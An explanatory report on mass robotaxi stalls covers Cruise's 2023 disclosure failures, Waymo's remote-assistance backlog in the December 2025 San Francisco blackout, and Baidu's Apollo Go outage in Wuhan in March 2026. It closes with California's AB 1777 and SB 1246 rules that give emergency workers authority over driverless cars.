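Cruise lost its permits over the way it reported the dragging as well as the dragging itself. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day, staff showed or tried to show regulators and city officials the full video, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw a version that ended at impact. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards government, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive its regulators.

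The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it said the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the software in all 950 of them. The chief executive resigned and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

California's legislature responded to the stalls in 2024 with a law on how emergency crews deal with driverless cars. Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, gives immobilizations as the main reason for that law. Cruise never operated under it. The company did not regain permission to run cars without a human driver, GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the business, and it was announced in February 2025 that the robotaxi service would not return.

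## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was Cruise's main rival and outlasted it. By December 2025 it had more than 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On 20 December, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of its cars to send requests for help to remote assistants at about the same time.

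### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The blackout began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. Fortune reported that it cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the company's customers in the city. Accounts differ on when the power went out, perhaps because it failed in stages. Waymo (2026), answering questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, wrote that some traffic signals were dark as early as noon. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* puts the start at about 1:09 p.m. and the peak two hours later. A San Francisco Standard article republished by Lightsource gives 2:30 p.m., 15 minutes after the fire department got the call to the substation.

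The first complaint about a Waymo came at about 2:30 p.m., when someone called 311, the city's non-emergency line, to report a robotaxi stopped under a dark traffic light at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started calling cars back to its depot, only because its own buildings had lost power. An hour later its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the service was still running.

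Between 4:30 p.m. and just after 10 p.m., callers to 311 made 20 reports of Waymos impeding traffic. One caller had spent almost 15 minutes on a bus that could not cross an intersection because a Waymo was in the way. Waymo said the problems began at about 5 p.m., when its cars' requests to remote assistants rose well above usual and the assistants took longer to respond.

At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the fire engine on Grant Avenue. Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later. The mayor sent five messages in three hours, with locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset, and the early ones got a thumbs-up emoji in reply, according to Mass Transit. Waymo announced the suspension publicly a little after 7 p.m. (Mission Local, 2025). At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote to the mayor that all the locations were clear. She said her staff had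 cleared them before 7 p.m. and had promised to tell him but had not. The cars returned to service on Sunday, except in areas that still had no power.

### How the queue formed

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo added this check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the blackout. The check had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests built up.

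For a single car the check is sensible, because it usually takes little time and might prevent a crash. On an ordinary day few signals are dark, and cars reach them at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need the check within the same few hours, and they all depend on the same group of people to answer. The result in San Francisco was a common-cause stop in which each car did what its designers intended.

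Such a queue can grow quickly even when demand exceeds capacity by less than a third. In an invented example, 70 assistants (close to the staffing Waymo later reported) take two minutes per request, so together they clear 35 a minute. Waits last only seconds while requests arrive at well below that rate. If 45 a minute arrive for half an hour, the backlog grows to 300 requests, and the last of them waits almost nine minutes. A car waiting that long could block a junction through several changes of the lights.

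The queue also clears slowly. If requests fall to 30 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only five a minute and need another hour to finish. The time per answer matters as much as the number of requests. When many drivers are improvising, an assistant may need three minutes to judge a junction. The same 70 people then clear about 23 requests a minute, and half an hour at 45 a minute leaves 650 waiting, the last for nearly 28 minutes. The calculation does not include the further requests that stopped cars may generate by blocking the cars behind them.

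The real rate of requests on 20 December was probably lower than 45 a minute. The 7,000 crossings over the eleven hours from noon average about 11 a minute, and the cars asked for confirmation at only some of them. Seventy assistants taking two minutes per request could easily have handled that. So the requests must have bunched tightly in the early evening, taken much longer than two minutes to answer, or included many about things other than dark signals. Or far fewer than 70 assistants may have been free to answer San Francisco's cars, since the same staff serve Waymo's other cities.

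Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing the number of requests. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote staff and reported that the companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene.

### What the stops did

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops there that lasted two minutes or more and, under the state's definition, needed outside help to end, an average of almost two per car. Official documents sometimes misreport this as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

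The count is a poor measure of disruption. Waymo points out that it includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. But a car that blocked a junction for an hour also counts only once, the same as a car that waited two minutes. The only firm conclusion about duration is that the cars stood still for a combined total of at least 53 hours.

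More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This makes a mass hardware or software breakdown unlikely, but the stops were not necessarily short. A car that waited 20 minutes for an answer and then crossed counts toward the 96% and may also count among the 7,000 successful crossings. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car manually, though some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

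According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires. One was the substation fire that caused the blackout. In the first days afterwards, a fire department spokesperson could not confirm the two fire incidents, but the department later gave evidence at the hearing that SFCTA summarised. The summary does not include what happened to the patient or any indication that the delays made either fire more damaging.

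City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. Waymo counts the team that coordinates with emergency crews among its remote assistants, so dispatchers and cars may have been waiting for some of the same people.

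Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said at the hearing that responders had to move many of the cars and had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The accounts may differ because Waymo did not learn of every car that a police officer or firefighter moved.

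### How many cars can one person look after?

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Not all the cars are on the road at once, so each assistant covers somewhat fewer than that.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. At the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, challenged Waymo about relying on people so far away in an emergency. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. Jain was probably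 right about transmission delay, since the distance adds very little time compared with a queue of several minutes. By Waymo's figures, a signal typically takes a quarter of a second to travel one way between a car and an assistant abroad, a tenth of a second longer than to an assistant in the United States.

A ratio of one to 43 looks alarming next to the best-known experimental result. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell asked 24 people to watch three to nine simulated driverless cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. The participants had to spot cars that might need human intervention and refer them to a separate operator. They did best with five to seven cars, and could manage nine for a while without getting significantly worse. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for intervention when a car was driving normally. The Assembly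 Committee on Transportation cited this result in its analysis of a bill that would require one remote worker for every five robotaxis.

But the experiment's participants watched their cars continuously, whereas Waymo's assistants do not watch a car until it sends them a request. How many cars each assistant can serve depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each answer takes. With the invented figure of two minutes per answer, 70 assistants can serve 3,000 cars if each car sends a request no more than once every 86 minutes on average. The same 70 assistants might therefore be more than enough for those cars on a normal Saturday but far too few during a blackout.

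A ratio of one to five would give Waymo 600 assistants if all 3,000 cars were on the road. At two minutes a request, they could clear 300 requests a minute. That is probably more than the 829 cars needed even on 20 December, and on most days most of the assistants would have little to do. A company could prepare for a surge more cheaply by reducing the number of questions its cars ask or by bringing in extra staff quickly. Jain told the hearing that Waymo already had systems for increasing the supply of assistants, but a queue still formed on 20 December, even though the company had two and a half hours between the first complaint and the surge.

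### Whose failure was it?

Waymo and vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman both blamed the jams on overloaded remote staff. Waymo called the blackout a "unique challenge", but Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, and it suspended the service less than an hour after requests surged. A single stationary car at 2:30 p.m. would have been a weak reason to shut down a citywide taxi service. The case for acting earlier is that Waymo also knew by 3 p.m. that its own buildings had lost power and that traffic signals had been dark for up to three hours. If it had stopped taking bookings then, fewer cars would have been waiting at dark junctions at 5 p.m.

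Suspending service early would also have caused problems, because some people needed a car after the blackout closed their train station. A suspension also doesn't take cars off the road at once, since each car has to find somewhere to park or drive back to its depot through more intersections without working traffic lights. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. One widely shared video showed many of them stuck outside the depot at 14th and Folsom streets.

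Before Waymo explained what had happened, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested several other possible causes. The blackout may have brought down wireless networks, which would have kept advice from reaching the cars. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since the assistants received many requests and nearly all the cars eventually drove on. Smith also wondered whether the cars had rejected the advice they got. Waymo's cars can do this, but nothing in the company's account suggests that they did.

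Smith's suspicion that Waymo managed the queue badly has more support. Waymo told the hearing in March that it had since created a system for ranking operational problems by urgency, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were inadequate. In the invented example, an assistant becomes free about every two seconds, so a car blocking a fire engine would get attention almost immediately if its request went to the front of the queue. If the assistants took requests in order of arrival, the same car could wait nine minutes behind others that weren't blocking anyone. But Waymo can only move the request to the front if it knows which car is blocking the fire engine, and on 20 December the people who could have told it were on hold.

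Smith also noticed in the pictures that some Waymos were blocking others. A resident of the Mission District counted five crowding the junction outside his home. When cars box each other in, an assistant who gives the one at the back permission to proceed wastes two minutes, because it can't move. Somebody has to see the whole group and free the cars in the right order. Smith doubted that a company could do this easily if it treated every car as independent.

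These problems were foreseeable. Smith and another scholar, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and cars obstructing roads, and in late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had recommended planning for emergencies. Thirteen Cruise cars had also stalled on Gough Street in 2022 when they could not get an answer from a remote adviser.

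### What Waymo changed, and what it kept to itself

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo but argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to cross without confirmation. Waymo has moved partly in that direction. By the end of January 2026, its staff could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their confirmation requests. Waymo had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so it could respond sooner.

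Reducing the number of requests addresses the cause of the queue. If the cars in the invented example send half as many requests, 22.5 a minute instead of 45, no backlog forms. But a person then checks fewer crossings when the junctions are most chaotic. This is the usual trade-off between false stops and failures to stop. An outsider can't judge whether it is a good one without knowing how often an assistant had told a car to stay where it was, a number missing from Waymo's answers to the commission. The change also requires Waymo to know which streets have lost power, which might be difficult after an earthquake.

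Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training. Waymo representative Sam Cooper conceded that the company "did not perform well" in dealing with emergency crews and said it now always kept a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The company was slower to release figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that at a meeting with state regulators on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer cited trade secrets in declining to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the 1,593 stops and an outline of the timing, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At the March hearing it would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants it had for each car in operation, or when it would have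 more capacity to respond. The obstruction times would be the most useful of these figures, because a fire crew needs to know how long a stopped car is likely to stay in its way.

The Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to more of California on 14 August 2026, eight months after the blackout. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December jams and the danger that cars would block trolley tracks. In May, the commission had asked Waymo for more detail on how it would protect riders during disruptions. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, explained that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for deciding whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

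Waymos had trouble in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when dozens got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park, after a fireworks display. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), which reported no injuries. An electric car that waits long enough can run out of charge and still block the road after traffic clears.

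On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Even so, one car blocked traffic at a flooded junction, and water disabled another elsewhere. These incidents involved crowds and water, so they do not show whether the changes Waymo made for dark traffic signals work.

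Waymo acted earlier before the next storms, pausing all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. on 23 November with no return date, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. The mayor thanked the company for the decision. Keeping the cars in their depots prevents them from blocking fire engines, but people who rely on the service have to find another way to travel in a storm.

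## Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, March 2026

Robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped on elevated ring roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan a little over three months after Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had been waiting for remote assistance at dark traffic signals, but the ring roads in Wuhan have no signals. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had its largest driverless operation in Wuhan.

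### The evening of 31 March

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars had probably stopped a little earlier. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger surnamed Zhou recalls boarding at about 8:30 p.m. and says the car stopped suddenly just over ten minutes later.

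The usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic police officer in an online news video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000, but AP (2026) reported only "hundreds" in Wuhan and more than 1,000 across all of Baidu's markets. The stopped cars therefore made up about a tenth of the local fleet by The Next Web's figure, or perhaps a quarter or more by AP's. The rest may have been parked, unaffected by the fault, or stopped where they bothered nobody.

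Some cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but there were collisions. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. The American regulator NHTSA had found no crashes among the Cruise immobilizations it reviewed, but Cruise's cars had stalled on city streets. On an expressway, a driver doing 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 64 metres to stop.

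### Stay in the car or get out?

How much danger a passenger faced depended on where the car stopped. One man's car stopped after turning a corner, according to his account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). He read on the screen that he should stay inside with his seat belt fastened and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, offered him a refund and said he could leave. The door opened normally and he walked away.

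A passenger surnamed Lu was stranded on the Third Ring Road, where large trucks were speeding past on both sides. His video showed that his calls on the car's emergency line were repeatedly cut off. He eventually got through on a telephone hotline, and an agent promised to send a specialist. Nobody had come after nearly an hour, so he called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. Zhou, also on an elevated road, waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came, until passing traffic police rescued her. She said Apollo Go still charged her the full fare.

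Most reports say the longest anyone was trapped was nearly two hours. That figure comes from very few witnesses, and several reporters may have interviewed the same person. But the accounts agree that help was slow and the company was hard to reach. One passenger called more than 20 times before getting an answer, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Passengers could open the doors, but anyone who got out in a middle lane would have had to cross fast traffic in the dark, on a road without pavements. Those who stayed inside had the protection of a seat belt and the car's bodywork, but other vehicles were already hitting stopped robotaxis. In Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), a passenger on an expressway says customer service told them to stay in the car. That advice is reasonable if help is five minutes away, but a two-hour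 wait exposes the passenger to traffic for much longer, and it may be better to ask the police to close a lane straight away.

The promise of five minutes was itself harmful, because it encouraged people to put off calling the police. It was presumably written for the breakdown of a single car. Passengers had no good source of better information. Wang reports that the app still showed Lu's trip as active, and an Apollo Go agent told City News Service that customer service knew of no wider malfunction and needed the vehicle's number to look into a case. To advise a passenger on whether to get out, an agent would need to know at least which lane the car was in and how long the rescue would take.

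### What caused the stops

Police called the cause a "system failure" in a preliminary finding and did not elaborate. A recorded message in Lu's car attributed the stop to a "network issue", and the agent had given a similar explanation to the man who walked away. Everything else published about the cause is inference. An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had repaired.

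Several outlets have nonetheless blamed a failure in the "cloud", the central computers that all the cars contact over a wireless network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems seemed more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at the same time.

The timing is good evidence that the stops had a common cause, but it doesn't show what that cause was. A faulty software update or map sent to every car could also stop many of them together, and Apollo Go had suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested either abnormal communication with the cloud or a weakness in the system's algorithms.

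Passengers reported making phone calls from the stopped cars, so the public mobile network was working at least for them. If the cars did lose their connection, the fault was more likely in Baidu's own systems, or in the cars' link to them, than in the mobile network as a whole. In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, the passenger on the expressway said police arranged for someone to drive his car to a safe place. Its motor, steering and brakes must still have worked, which makes it harder to explain why it had stopped in traffic.

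### What a car can do without its server

A robotaxi's own computers normally drive it, using sensors and a map stored in the car. The company's server assigns trips, distributes updates and connects the car to remote staff. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that this reliance on a central server makes robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. But how vulnerable they are depends on what each car does when it loses contact with the server.

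A car in good order could finish its trip without a connection, but nobody could help it remotely if it ran into trouble, and the company could not pass on a police request to move it. That might be acceptable for a minute, and any car that uses tunnels has to handle short losses of connection anyway, but it is harder to justify for a long journey across a city.

Leaving the expressway at the next exit would be a good compromise. At 72 km/h, a car reaches an exit two kilometres away in 100 seconds, and it can then stop on a side street where the passenger can get out. A moving car is also much less of a hazard to traffic behind it. A driver at 80 km/h needs 64 metres to stop for a stationary car, but would take nearly half a minute to close that same gap with a car moving at 72 km/h.

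When the next exit is too far away, the car could pull onto the shoulder if the elevated road has one wide enough. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A car can do this without a server if the manufacturer has put everything needed for the manoeuvre on board.

Baidu may not have done so, because its remote staff have a larger role than Waymo's. *Comparing Robotaxis* describes Smith's rides in both companies' cars in early 2025. When an Apollo Go car needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steers, brakes and accelerates it, whereas Waymo's staff only give advice. On one congested freeway, Smith's Apollo Go car got stuck between two streams of merging vehicles until, he suspected, a remote driver got it out. If the cars relied on remote drivers for difficult lane changes, they would have lost the help they needed to reach the shoulder when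 they lost their connection.

Another possibility is that Baidu had programmed its cars to stop as soon as they lost contact, on the principle that a driverless car should not drive unsupervised. TechNode's analysts suspected a "safe stop" mechanism that did not adequately account for how a large-scale failure would affect traffic. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the stops as the system actively protecting safety. That defence is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but stopping immediately in the middle lane of a ring road puts the passenger in danger that a few more minutes of driving would probably have avoided.

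The driving software itself may also have failed. In that case it could not reliably judge whether a lane change was safe, and stopping in the lane may have been the best option. The on-screen message referred to an abnormality in the driving system, although Baidu may use the same wording for every kind of breakdown.

A year before the outage, Smith wrote that he did not know what an Apollo Go car would do if its remote driver failed to take over. He thought the answer would determine whether Apollo Go's cars, like Waymo's, were properly level 4 or arguably level 3. If the investigation confirms that a lost connection stopped the cars in the middle lanes, level 3 would fit them better. Baidu could have found out beforehand what the cars would do by disconnecting one from the server in a test with a safety driver on board.

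### The permit suspension

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan on 1 April. On 14 April, China's ministries of industry, public security and transport met to discuss road tests of automated vehicles. They told local authorities to carry out comprehensive self-assessments, supervise safety more closely and improve their emergency response, according to *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). That official notice refers only to "recent safety events". Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that the ministries also planned a system to evaluate the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level.

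China had also stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report of 29 April carried in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Regulators had frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, but that was to calm public anger in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

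The suspension limited how many more cars a single fault could stop, but it did not change how the cars already on the road behaved. Pony.ai and another Chinese operator, WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. Until the authorities knew what had happened in Wuhan, they could not rule out a similar weakness in those companies' fleets. That is the argument for including them in the freeze, though it may seem unfair because they had not caused the outage.

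The authorities have since lifted the suspension, at least in part. Bloomberg's sources said the national review finished in late June and permits were gradually resuming in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta, an automated-driving developer, received one of the first permits, for trials in Shenzhen. Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026) reported the company's own announcement of the permit on 21 July, so there is better evidence for the resumption than for the suspension.

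Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage by then. The regulators may know much more than they have published, and may have shared it privately with the other operators. If they have not, those companies have had to review their own systems without knowing which fault to look for.

Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars again in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could book them in three districts. FintecDaily described the return as a limited trial that avoided the busy centre. Some users in Caidian district could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. In its third-quarter results, Baidu reported progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong and claimed an excellent safety record, according to the summary in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The summary does not mention Wuhan.

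China's legislature began considering a revision of the road traffic safety law on 25 August. Under the draft, an automated car would have to pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules before going on the road. The manufacturer or importer would be penalised for traffic offences committed while the car was driving itself, and would have to prove any claim that the automated system was not involved. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents the draft as a response to the outage. The outage may have added urgency, but the industry ministry had already published a draft safety standard for automated driving in February.

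Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app a week before the draft law appeared. The notice now lists network faults, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride. Passengers cannot check before getting in whether the car could leave a ring road by itself if any of these happened.

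## Giving police and firefighters authority over driverless cars

When a driverless car blocks the way, police have no driver to give orders to. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. In Wuhan, some stranded passengers got out only after they called the police or traffic police happened to pass. California law now lets emergency workers reach a person at the company, order driverless cars out of an area, move or disable a car by hand, and start proceedings that may end in a penalty.

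Most of these powers come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), or AB 1777. The governor approved it on 27 September 2024, and its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. They apply to companies whose cars run with no human operator on board. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations to go with the law.

### Getting someone on the phone

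Under AB 1777, a company must keep a dedicated telephone line open to emergency officials whenever one of its cars is on a public road, and a person must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice device so that an official next to it can reach a remote operator just as quickly. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs, so a company can't comply just by having a call centre answer within 30 seconds and then put the official on hold.

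Waymo could probably have met the time limit even on the night of the blackout. City dispatchers called its hotline 31 times. At ten minutes each, the calls would have taken about five hours in total. A few people assigned only to the hotline could have handled that over the evening, despite the surge in requests from the cars.

After answering the phone, the operator still has to identify the right car. AB 1777 requires the person on the line to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", which for a fleet of thousands can only mean a good map on a screen. Even then, the operator cannot move a car that has lost its connection or has no room to move.

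An official beside the car may also not know what it is about to do. The DMV had proposed an indicator, visible from outside, showing whether the car was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The department dropped this proposal after hearing from the industry, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected. The California State Assembly says companies must instead explain in a written plan for first responders how to tell whether a car is in autonomous mode, but a firefighter is unlikely to consult the plan during a fire.

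### Two minutes to give an order

An emergency geofence is an electronic order to driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Under AB 1777, an official can describe the area by a street address, a junction or coordinates, and can send the order by any commonly available means. The order must state how long it will last, and the official can extend it. The company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving the order.

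The two minutes cover only part of the process. Suppose a gas main breaks and the officer in charge asks a dispatcher by radio to keep cars out of the surrounding blocks for two hours. The dispatcher sends a written message to each company, and the two minutes start when the company receives it. Its staff or software must then turn the description into an area on the map, which takes some judgement if the message names only a junction. The company has complied once it sends an instruction to its cars.

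The cars still have to receive the instruction over the mobile network, plan a way out and drive it. A car 400 metres from the edge of the area needs 72 seconds to leave at 20 km/h on a clear street, but 12 minutes in traffic moving at 2 km/h. The company has met its deadline even if a car cannot leave because other vehicles are close in front and behind.

A car may be unable to leave even when there is room to drive. The only way out may be across a fire hose, or through a dark junction where the car waits for advice from a remote assistant. SFMTA warned the DMV that a car whose map omits some of the city's roads may be unable to use them for a detour or an evacuation, and may block them for everyone else.

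The gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, shows that ordering a driverless car to leave does little when it is boxed in. The website Live in the Future counts at least six steps between a first responder's command and a car's departure, and claims that all of them failed that night. The last failure was enough to keep the cars there, because they were surrounded by traffic and could not have left even if the order had reached every car instantly. Officials probably could not have used a geofence to keep cars away beforehand either, because AB 1777 defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", and a fireworks display is neither sudden nor unexpected.

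The DMV first considered a stricter rule. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft that marks the changes, shows that the department originally defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless cars were prohibited until the agency that issued the order let them return. SFMTA objected to requiring the agency's permission, because an order expires by itself under AB 1777, whereas the original definition would have made busy dispatchers cancel each one. Others complained that the definition went beyond the law. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed and changed the definition to an area that the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid.

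The change solved the dispatchers' problem but also removed the outright ban. The California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still states that any car inside the zone "must exit" and that no more may enter. It adds that a company that violates this may have its permit restricted or suspended. A fire chief who has read only the press release may expect the street to be empty after two minutes, but the regulation does not guarantee that.

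Police and fire departments also have to arrange in advance to use geofences. Once an official gives notice, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the information needed to start sending orders. A department that gave notice on the day the law took effect might have had to wait until mid-August.

From July 2028, companies will also have to acknowledge a geofence order within two minutes. This will confirm that the order arrived, but neither the current law nor the new one requires a company to report how many of its cars are still inside the area. An officer deciding which street to send a fire engine down would find that number more useful than an acknowledgement.

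### Moving a car by hand

If a robotaxi has ordinary controls, the simplest way to move it is to get in, switch off the driving system and drive. AB 1777 requires companies whose cars have such an override to give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and to train them to use it. The provision does not name ambulance crews, and the law does not require cars to have an override.

Even a driverless car that a person can drive manually may be hard to get moving. A release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a driverless car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. Training is partly meant to shorten that time.

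Another method is to put the car in neutral, which disconnects the motor from the wheels, release the brakes, and push the car while somebody steers. This is easy on level ground, where keeping a two-tonne car rolling takes roughly 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase. On a slope of one in ten, just holding the car still takes nearly 2,000 newtons, so two firefighters could not push it uphill and might not be able to stop it from rolling away downhill.

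In 2026, Cortese introduced SB 1246, a California bill to strengthen the rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March draft required every commercial driverless car to have an "emergency steering wheel" that first responders could reach. This was a problem for Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel. Later versions dropped this requirement. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that federal law might override parts of the bill, since states generally may not set vehicle safety standards inconsistent with federal ones.

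SB 1246 as enacted relies on remote staff instead. If a commercial car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it still. Because the law joins these abilities with "or", a company might argue that one of them is enough. If staff could only turn the car off, it would still block the street, but the law would then require the company to send a technician or a tow truck. The DMV may not let a company deploy a car that does not comply.

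All the remote methods need a working connection. In Wuhan, where a lost connection is one suspected cause of the stops, police arranged for someone to drive one of the cars to a safe place. If a car without a steering wheel lost its connection, someone would have to come and tow it or release it by hand.

### Notices and reports

Before AB 1777, officers in California had no way to issue a notice to a company for a traffic violation by a driverless car. The law created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. AB 1777 kept this part of the law inactive until the DMV had issued regulations, which the department adopted only on 28 April 2026. The officers' power to issue notices therefore cannot have started on 1 January 2026, as the California State Assembly's background paper says.

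The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. According to the State Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do after receiving a notice.

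The DMV is now better equipped to act on a pattern of violations than it was with Cruise in 2023. Under the April 2026 regulations, it can order a company to run fewer cars, keep them out of certain areas or weather, limit their hours, or put a person back in each car.

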